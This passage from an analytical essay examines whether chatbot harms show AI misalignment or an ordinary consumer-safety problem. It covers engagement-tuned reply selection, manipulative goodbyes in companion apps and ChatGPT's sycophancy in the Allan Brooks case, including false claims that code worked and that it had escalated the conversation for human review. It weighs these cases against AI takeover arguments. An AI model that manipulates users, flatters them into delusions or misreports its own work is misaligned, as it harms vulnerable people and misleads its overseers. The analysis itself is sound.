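| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on the thirtieth day, a gain of 30% means that 13% were. In other tests, which measured only conversation length, the gain was as high as 70%.

The scorer that lengthened conversations the most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. "Engagement" can mean different things even within one company, and a chatbot that excels at one may be mediocre at another. Chai also tried scorers that predicted users' star ratings, which measure approval rather than engagement, and these lengthened conversations by less than 10%. Users had given the top rating to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish good replies from very good ones.

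Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot because they enjoy it. They did not measure whether users were happier, lonelier or more dependent after a month.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

If a chatbot favors longer conversations, the effect should be easy to see when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested this on six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, an AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

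The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced none. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves, but Flourish is only one app and may differ from the others in many ways.

The results do not show that anyone trained the chatbots to discourage users from leaving. Chai, which had published its method of selecting replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five apps that did this, although it may have changed its methods in the two years between the studies. On Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create these characters, and can write a jealous boyfriend who objects when people leave. De Freitas and colleagues say the behavior could come from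 optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning, and they leave the question open. Their audit is therefore weak evidence about how Character.AI trained its models, but better evidence that the company had not stopped its chatbots from discouraging users from leaving.

These replies keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.2 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them, they sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. A second experiment found that this reply worked just as well after five minutes as after 15, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship.

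Questionnaires suggested that people had stayed out of curiosity or irritation rather than enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. This casts serious doubt on Chai's assumption that longer conversations mean happier users. A scorer trained on conversation length would count every extra message as a success, even those in which the person was trying to leave.

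In a final experiment, people only read the replies. The needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to stop using the app, but the ones that teased one more thing did not. A company that optimized for session length might end up with all of these replies, while one that tracked return visits over a month would probably lose the needy ones and keep the teasing ones, which users are less likely to resent.

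### How OpenAI chose its signals and its versions

The evidence about OpenAI mostly concerns user approval and how the company chose between model versions. OpenAI said that its update of April 25, 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including one to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days before that assessment, describes user ratings as a regular part of how the company trains its models, so ratings may have influenced earlier versions too.

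Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of that decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them down to a handful, which the company then tried on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations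 going and to validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway.

If this is right, engagement helped decide which model hundreds of millions of people used, whether or not it was ever a reward signal. Choosing among a handful of versions is mild optimization compared with training. But OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the company often favored the version that people returned to, and built the next one on top of it, the effect could accumulate. The reporting establishes that engagement influenced the choice only in the case of HH.

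HH was also not the only sycophantic version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. GG was presumably the version in use when Adam Raine died on April 11. A ratings signal that OpenAI added in April cannot have caused the flattery in a March version, though ratings it was already using might have.

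OpenAI denies trying to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users have done what they came for. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. The denial covers session length but not return visits, which are also a form of engagement. OpenAI's May 2025 list of reward signals includes neither, but the list ends with "and so on," so it may be incomplete.

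A count of returning users does not distinguish someone who gets good help with a spreadsheet from someone who can no longer get through an evening without ChatGPT.

The pressure to raise that count continued after HH. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal would give anyone choosing between two versions a reason to prefer the one that people returned to, but growth targets are ordinary in business, and this one does not show that OpenAI trained a model on engagement.

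Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI was slow to add break reminders. After the company's trial with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users, safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months. Their criticism of the study was reasonable, but such a simple precaution hardly needs a rigorous trial to justify it.

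### What the lawsuits allege about engagement

The plaintiffs go further and allege that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to create dependence. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the Raines bases much of this argument on OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, which the company now calls the Model Spec.

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told the model to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. OpenAI replaced them in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The new guidelines told the model to give people with mental health problems a space to feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the complaint from the Raines' side,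 says OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision."

This claim differs from the claim that OpenAI rewarded engagement. OpenAI scores replies partly on whether they follow its guidelines, so a new rule can change the model's behavior through training without any engagement score. If the lawyers are right about the motive, OpenAI pursued engagement through its guidelines.

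The guidelines are public, but the lawyers infer the motive. OpenAI could have wanted the chatbot to keep talking for the same reason a crisis counselor tries not to hang up on a suicidal caller. The lawyers also read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote covers only content that promotes or depicts self-harm. Someone who describes their own suicidal thoughts is not obviously asking for that.

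The lawyers point out that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April. *News Alert* adds that the share of chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The February guidelines may have contributed to these increases, but we would also expect them if a teenager in a worsening crisis turned to ChatGPT more and more. One person's record isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI could check whether its other users' chats changed in a similar way at the time.

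The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concentrates on product features. It alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, drew people further in, and that ChatGPT prolongs conversations by suggesting ways to continue them. It also alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its displays of emotion encourage people to confide in it. The complaint says OpenAI benefits from the extra use by gaining training data and selling more subscriptions.

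Florida also says OpenAI designed sycophancy to manipulate users. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic version of ChatGPT within days. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no." But "yes" is the right answer to many questions, and nobody can tell from a count of answers what anyone at OpenAI intended.

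Florida cites the case of Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that he was making a mathematical breakthrough. According to the state, ChatGPT told him that he would need a paid subscription to develop it fully, and he bought one. A model trained to sell subscriptions might give that advice, but so might a model that was simply continuing a story about a great discovery, in which the discoverer would naturally need better tools.

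The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 similarly allege that it made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied by citing its protections, including the break reminders that it had been slow to add.

*OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reported that a coalition of states had asked OpenAI for documents about its activities. The most useful documents would list the reward signals for each version of GPT-4o, how much weight each signal had, and the A/B test results OpenAI had when it chose which version to release.

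### Explanations that do not depend on engagement

Some of the alleged harms could have happened even if no company had measured engagement or approval. Base models imitate human writing, including threats and abuse, and a role-play app prompts them to imitate it.

OpenAI had seen signs of these harms before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using one of OpenAI's language models, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Ratings from ChatGPT users cannot have caused this, because ChatGPT had not yet been released. In 2023, when Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, the chatbot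 made threats and told a journalist that it loved him. Training for users' approval probably would not produce threats, but imitating fiction could, because threats are common there.

Imitation therefore explains cruelty, such as the insults that Kentucky alleges against Character.AI, better than engagement does. It also accounts for much of the romantic and sexual material on role-play apps, and probably for the most theatrical farewells, in which a character grabs the user by the arm. It is much worse at explaining why ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering in the spring of 2025, since human writing had not suddenly become more flattering.

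Selecting for engagement can also amplify what a chatbot learned by imitation. Chai's chatbot learned from novels, and a scorer then chose whichever of its four drafts was most likely to keep the user talking. If melodrama held users' attention, they would have seen more of it than they would have without the scorer. De Freitas and colleagues mention Chai in connection with a 2023 news report about a man who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. It is unclear whether a scorer contributed to his death. Chai could have compared conversations from the two groups in its tests to check whether its scorer made harmful replies more common.

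Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation are another possible cause. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. According to OpenAI test results cited by the Raines' lawyers, GPT-4o properly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but only 73.5% in tests that were whole conversations. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

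Safeguards that weaken in long conversations explain the mixture of replies in Adam's case better than training for engagement does. OpenAI's defense cites many referrals to help, which would be odd from a model trained only to keep him talking. But weakening safeguards cannot explain the manipulative farewells, which came after only four exchanges, or why some people had such long conversations. If flattery, memory and follow-up questions made conversations longer, training for engagement may have contributed indirectly, by bringing more people to the point at which the safeguards failed.

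Missing age checks are the best explanation for sexual conversations with children, and complaints about missing checks extend beyond role-play apps. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's office alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age verification and that the paid version asked for an age without checking it. Even a perfect age check helps only if the company then treats children differently. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but Florida objects that they work only when a family chooses to link a child's account to a parent's.

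According to Florida, a former OpenAI safety researcher who examined Brooks's chat logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Rates that high suggest a general habit of pleasing the user, which training on approval tends to produce. Cruel characters in the training data do not explain his case or those of the other adults whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced, and age checks would not have protected any of them.

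## Why do some see an early sign of catastrophe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not base their argument on how many people chatbots have hurt. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that chatbots have also done a lot of good, for example by helping with diagnoses that had stumped doctors. They argue instead from the way the harm happens. Their argument has roughly five premises:

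1. Chatbots will readily agree that feeding someone's psychosis is wrong, and they can describe how to avoid it.
2. When they talk to people who are losing touch with reality, they often feed the psychosis anyway.
3. Their developers did not want this, and failed to stop it despite months of effort and bad publicity.
4. Training has therefore given these models drives that differ from what the developers intended, and the developers' methods suppress the symptoms without changing the drives.
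5. A superintelligent AI made in the same way would also have unintended drives, and humanity would not survive its pursuit of them.

The first three premises are claims about existing chatbots. Premise 4 is an inference from them, and most of the case for premise 5 is in the book.

*Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) quotes Soares as saying that Adam Raine's case showed "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic if these AIs grow smarter." This is easy to misread as a prediction that small harms will become large ones, which the supplement disclaims. The two statements are consistent if the AI's abilities grow while the fault in its training stays the same.

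Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a man called John to argue that the number of victims doesn't matter. John agrees that it is bad to inflame psychosis, even in people who are prone to it, and that telling such a person he is a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. He then says exactly that to friends who are close to a psychotic episode. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should give John enormous power, however many other people he helps and even if his friends would have become ill without him.

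The John argument therefore works for Yudkowsky and Soares as long as chatbots say such things to people experiencing psychosis, whether or not the chatbots caused it. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected contain thousands of examples.

The analogy is weaker on why John does it. When a man says one thing and does another, we suspect hypocrisy because we assume the same beliefs guide his words and his conduct. A chatbot's reply depends heavily on the text before it, so its answer to an abstract question may be a poor guide to what it will write in the middle of a long story. Yudkowsky and Soares say the reason makes no difference. That seems right for deciding whether to trust John with power, but the reason matters a great deal for predicting what a more capable John would do.

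They also concede, importantly, that ChatGPT does not seem to be strategic about causing psychosis. If it has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it doesn't try to get him to pay vulnerable people to talk to it. They see it pushing individual users toward psychosis, but not consistently trying to cause as much psychosis as possible.

They expect companies to make the problem much rarer, because current training methods are good at suppressing visible bad behavior. But they think the underlying cause would remain and other strange behavior would appear. Barnett and colleagues, who asked for testable predictions, could fairly object that the theory fits whether the delusions persist or disappear. Still, the theory does seem to predict that training a model to stop encouraging delusions about physics would not also stop it from misleading users in situations quite unlike the training examples.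 If it did, that would suggest that the training had changed more than a symptom.

### The Allan Brooks conversations

Yudkowsky and Soares take one of their main examples from a New York Times investigation, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* (2025). Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, gave the newspaper his entire ChatGPT history. He had no history of mental illness. Over 21 days in May 2025, he spent 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply.

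Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began on May 6, when his eight-year-old son showed him a video about the digits of pi and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He then said that current ways of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful." Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where ChatGPT's tone began to change from accurate to flattering. By midnight, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that his vague idea could revolutionize mathematics. Brooks, who had not graduated from high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

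They developed the idea into a theory that ChatGPT called Chronoarithmics, in which numbers emerge over time. When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT wrote programs that tried to use the theory to break the encryption protecting online payments. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT falsely reported that they had worked. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the formulas and programs for the newspaper and was not persuaded. He said that language models often cheat when asked to verify something with code.

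Brooks could now supposedly break encryption, so he had to warn the world. ChatGPT drafted messages for him to send to security experts and government agencies. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. It also suggested that his theory could lead to a levitation machine and a way of talking to animals, and gave him links to equipment to buy. He skipped meals, slept less and used more cannabis. Some of his friends came to believe in the discovery too.

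Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. Eventually he described the theory and what it could supposedly do to Google's Gemini, a chatbot he used at work. Gemini said the chance that the theory was true was "approaching 0%." He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it admitted that the discovery was not real.

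The reporters then tested whether Gemini was more sensible than ChatGPT or had simply not been part of the earlier conversation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation and asked each model for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the conversation the excerpt came from. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

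Experts disagree about Brooks's condition. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### Steven Adler's analysis

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for about four years, obtained the full transcript and read it in the fall of 2025. One of the parts he found most painful came after the delusion had broken, when Brooks told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) includes passages of Adler's account in which ChatGPT says it is escalating the conversation, and later that it has submitted several critical flags and that a human will review the case. None of this was true, because ChatGPT has no way to request a review.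 *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler asked OpenAI whether it had gained this ability since he left. The company said it had not.

By then Brooks wanted somebody at OpenAI to know what had happened, not to hear that he was a genius, and ChatGPT told him that somebody would. A tendency to say whatever will satisfy the user at that moment explains both the theory and the false reports, while a drive to produce delusions would not explain the false reports.

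Adler also analyzed the chat with *classifiers*, programs that label messages, which OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT and released publicly. They found the very high rates of agreement and flattery that Florida cites in its complaint. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, Adler used a sample of 200 messages, so the rates are approximate. Landymore notes in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had not said whether it was using these tools on real conversations. Adler thought OpenAI could detect the problem but had not connected the detector to the rest of its safety system. The Raines allege the same about the flags on their son's messages.

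OpenAI's support staff did little better. When Brooks wrote that ChatGPT had severely affected his mental health, the reply explained how to change the name it called him. A later message acknowledged a critical failure in the company's safeguards.

Adler does not share Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. He told Nolan that he didn't think the problems were intrinsic to AI, meaning impossible to solve. He attributed them to a mixture of product design, the models' tendencies, the way some people use chatbots, and poor support from companies. His suggestions include using existing safety tools and nudging people to end a long chat and start a new one. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

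### Do chatbots recognize what is happening?

Premise 1 affects what we should expect from more capable models. If ChatGPT did not recognize that Brooks was in trouble, it made a mistake, and more capable models tend to make fewer mistakes. If it recognized the trouble and carried on anyway, greater capability would not help.

A chatbot that can recite a rule may still fail to recognize when it applies. DT Next quotes Toner comparing chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to a scene. Two hundred messages into a story like Brooks's, telling the user to get some sleep would disrupt the scene. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, said that chatbots can have trouble recognizing when a long conversation has become absurd.

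But sometimes the user says outright what is wrong. Brooks asked on the first night whether he sounded delusional. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a religious mania that almost killed him. In his logs, ChatGPT persisted even after he told it he was worried he was delusional. Neither case required the chatbot to pick up subtle clues. The length of the conversation is also only a partial excuse, since fewer than 20 messages were enough to draw in Claude and Gemini.

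A weakness of the test of Claude and Gemini, though, is that the excerpts contained ChatGPT's flattery, so both models were continuing a conversation in which the chatbot had already endorsed the theory. Gemini's correct answer to Brooks is also hard to interpret. By then he had begun to doubt the theory and was asking for an assessment, so Gemini may partly have been going along with his doubts.

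A better experiment would stop a conversation at message 200 and give the transcript to a fresh copy of the same model, presented as a conversation between two strangers. If the copy described the person as seemingly delusional while the original kept praising his theory, this would show that the model can recognize the situation from the same text. That would support premise 1 much more strongly than the model's ability to answer an abstract question about psychosis. It would still not prove that the original had recognized anything while writing its replies.

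### Were the developers really trying?

The supplement's evidence for premise 3 is mostly about OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, ChatGPT's standing instructions were to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe." By April 28, OpenAI had replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later changed its training as well, and GPT-5 was less sycophantic. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that reports of delusions still continued all summer.

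These facts are also consistent with a company that was not trying very hard. OpenAI came close to asking for the behavior in its original instructions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman and other company leaders had been getting strange emails since March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

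Brooks probably talked to GG, the version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew the April update. In a podcast summarized on StationLM's *Galaxy Brain*, Hill says the company knew that version was too sycophantic but left it in place, she thinks because it didn't realize how bad the effects were. If so, Brooks's case is not an example of a developer trying to remove a fault and failing.

Yudkowsky himself has described the commercial motive. In an interview quoted by Longreads, an online magazine, he asked what a person slowly going insane looks like to a corporation, and answered, "It looks like an additional monthly user." But if companies had a reason to tolerate the problem, its persistence is weaker evidence that it was hard to fix. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that the company wanted people to return regularly but not to stay for hours.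 She described this as optimizing for retention rather than engagement, though retention is also a commercial goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that more than one company's chatbots had the weakness, and that companies soon came under intense pressure to fix it. Moore and colleagues note that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. Yudkowsky and Soares could also accept that the effort was halfhearted and argue that companies will build superintelligence under the same commercial pressures, when a halfhearted effort would be fatal. That may be true, but it is an argument about companies and the governments that regulate them, and it would apply even if models were fairly easy to train safely.

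Outsiders cannot easily judge how hard a company tried. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies tend to publish the analyses that make them look good.

### Are the models' drives alien?

Premise 4 depends on developers not getting what they train for. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that chatbots have "weird, alien drives that are only tangentially related to operator intent." The Brooks transcript is weak evidence for this. If users rewarded flattery and the model learned to flatter, training produced roughly what it rewarded, and the reward was at fault. Cult leaders and con artists also flatter people into false beliefs. Even the thriller plot has an ordinary explanation. The Stanford researcher Jared Moore, who read parts of the transcript, suggested that chatbots may have picked up such plots from fiction in their training data, and that the cliffhangers might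 come from optimizing for engagement.

Nobody rewarded ChatGPT for telling a recruiter that spies were watching him. Its tendency to please people carried over into a situation that its developers had probably never tested, with results they did not want. But a poor proxy for what they wanted is enough to explain this, so the evidence better supports an argument about catastrophe that requires only poor proxies.

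### Catastrophe without a scheming AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, made such an argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins with pairs of similar-sounding goals, one much easier to measure than the other. For example, it is easier to tell whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have helped them work out what is true, and easier to reduce a person's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge.

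Trial and error works well for the measurable goal in each pair. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but nobody learns from this whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning can try a vast number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we achieve measurable goals and how well we achieve the others.

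In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper," people at first notice when a proxy fails and either improve it or add a restriction. But as AI systems take over more of the economy and government, finding and fixing bad proxies becomes too complicated for people. They delegate it to other AI systems, which pursue easily measured goals of their own. Companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces improve the public's sense of security by hiding their failures. A country that holds back falls behind its rivals. People may never agree that something has gone wrong, because for a while they are getting richer, and because the systems are also optimizing for the appearance of success.

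The essay also describes a more sudden disaster, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them get it. The chatbot cases have little bearing on this scenario. Nothing in Brooks's transcript suggests that ChatGPT flattered him to gain something it could use later.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a related example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are designed to maximize clicks. They can do this by learning what each user likes, but also by changing users so that it is easier to predict what they will click on. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable. An algorithm that learned which sequences of posts led to more clicks later could therefore push people toward extremes without any understanding of politics.

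Russell's example is plausible but not well documented, because outsiders have little access to the data that would show whether it happened. The chatbot cases are better documented, and readers of Brooks's transcript can trace how a remark about pi grew into a mission to save the world. A chatbot also has many more options than a recommendation algorithm, because it writes something new for each user instead of choosing from what other people have posted.

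However, Russell's mechanism requires a reward that depends on what the user does later. Training on thumbs-up ratings of single replies would teach a chatbot to please users as they are, but would not particularly reward changing them over several weeks. OpenAI came closer to his example when it chose a version that more people came back to every day.

Christiano's scenario also requires many systems to fail together, whereas Brooks escaped by asking another chatbot. If everyone's second opinion came from a system with the same fault, fewer people would escape. In the New York Times test, chatbots from three companies failed in much the same way, which gives some reason to worry. But when researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London gave five later models a simulated user with delusions in 2026, they found that some were much safer than others, according to 404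 Media.

### Relationships as a small alignment problem

Some writers on AI safety treat unhealthy relationships between people and chatbots as a small version of the whole alignment problem. To fix these relationships, developers would have to distinguish what people like from what is good for them, and turn that distinction into something they can train on. They would have to check that they had removed the fault and not just hidden it. Someone would also have to get companies to adopt the better version when users preferred the worse one. Developers of far more powerful AI would face the same tasks with much less room for error.

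This view is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because it treats today's chatbots as a partial success. A chatbot that flatters people has learned a good deal about what they want. It is much closer to having good values than the hypothetical AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. The remaining gap can still cause serious harm when a company optimizes hard for what people like. People who take this view may make an exception for an AI that schemes against its developers, since experience with unhealthy relationships might not prepare anyone for that.

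A less careful version of the argument treats the dependence itself as the danger. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) warns that chatbots may lead to "species suicide." Its clearest evidence is that ChatGPT, when asked how it would take over the world, said it would start by making itself too helpful to live without. This is weak evidence, because human writing includes many stories about AI takeovers, and a model trained on that writing can produce such a plan on request whatever its own tendencies are.

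### The cases and the four steps

The chatbot cases fit the early steps of the catastrophe argument much better than the last one.

| Step | How well the cases illustrate it |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a proxy | Well for ChatGPT, since OpenAI has said that it rewarded user ratings; unknown for Character.AI |
| 2. The model acquires unintended tendencies | Fairly well for flattery, much less well for encouraging self-harm |
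| 3. Developers cannot reliably find or remove them | Partly, since OpenAI's release tests missed the problem but its own classifiers could detect it |
| 4. A far more capable system pursues them strategically and resists correction | Not at all |

Step 3 is the hardest to assess. In the catastrophe argument, developers fail to find the fault even though they are looking for it, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. ChatGPT flattered Brooks openly for three weeks, and OpenAI could have detected this by running a program it already had. The case is worrying for a different reason, because it shows that a developer can miss an obvious fault.

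For step 4, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a detailed statement of the argument, lists two of the properties a dangerous system would need. It would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and it would make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. Of these abilities, the chatbot cases involve only persuasion. ChatGPT persuaded Brooks, a skeptical man with no history of mental illness, that he had to save the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares count such cases as a small amount of evidence about how easily AI could manipulate healthy people. But one skeptical answer from another chatbot did much to free Brooks from this belief, so the persuasion was not very robust.

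ChatGPT's false reports about itself are the closest thing in the transcript to resisting correction. If Brooks had believed them, he would have had no reason to contact OpenAI, and the company would have lost a chance to learn of the problem. But that would have been a side effect of reassuring him, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT was trying to protect itself.

The cases also lack the irreversibility that would make a failure catastrophic. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said people eventually could not undo this, because the AI systems would be able to stop them and because almost everyone doing anything, counting the AI systems, would be against it. By contrast, OpenAI could still withdraw its April update. It had more trouble retiring GPT-4o altogether, and Futurism notes that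 a first attempt failed. The opposition came from people attached to the model, and OpenAI eventually retired it anyway.

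## Why do others see an ordinary consumer-safety problem?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the best-known defenders of the view that society can manage AI much as it has managed earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that chatbots can be misaligned and count toxic replies as an everyday example. They distinguish this from misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, which they call by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

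They call a risk "speculative" if it might really be zero and more observation or research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Observations of today's chatbots could likewise count for or against catastrophic misalignment. People who hold the consumer-safety reading have four main arguments that these particular harms count for very little as evidence.

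### The company got what it paid for

One explanation is that companies built chatbots to keep people coming back and put up with the damage. If so, the conflict is between a company and its customers, and the model worked as intended. The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 argue along these lines. Their lawyers described a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument more generally, expecting many of AI's large-scale harms to "arise from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests."

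OpenAI may not have gotten the behavior it wanted, though. It wanted people to return to ChatGPT, but it did not want to withdraw an update within days or defend itself in nine state courts. Character.AI's chief executive partly blamed legal trouble for the company's bankruptcy. Because these chatbots hurt the companies that made them, they are poor examples of models that serve their makers' interests.

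A defender of the argument could answer that a factory owner who pollutes a river doesn't want dead fish either. The owner wants cheap production and tolerates killing the fish, and nobody would call the factory misaligned. This comparison works if the chatbot company understood the damage as well as the factory owner does. But OpenAI seems to have worked out only after releasing its April 2025 changes how they had combined to produce flattery.

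Internal records could settle how much OpenAI knew. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states for records on how it keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, and how sycophantic ChatGPT is, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). If the records show that executives saw people coming to harm and accepted it to gain more users, the argument that this is an ordinary consumer-safety problem will be much stronger.

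The best reply to the consumer-safety view is that a similar fault appears where no company profits from it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Anthropic models that do sloppy work on difficult projects, oversell the results, and sometimes make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. Customers who pay for working software don't want to be told that it works when it doesn't, so Anthropic has good reason to prevent this. The essay mostly reports one person's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and its author acknowledges using AI in ways that probably make the problem more common. But if models learn to look good instead of doing good work, in programming as well as in conversation, companies' desire to keep users talking can't be the whole explanation.

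It also wouldn't be reassuring if models did exactly what companies pay for, because that is roughly how people lose control in the slower of Christiano's two scenarios.

### The chatbots do not plan

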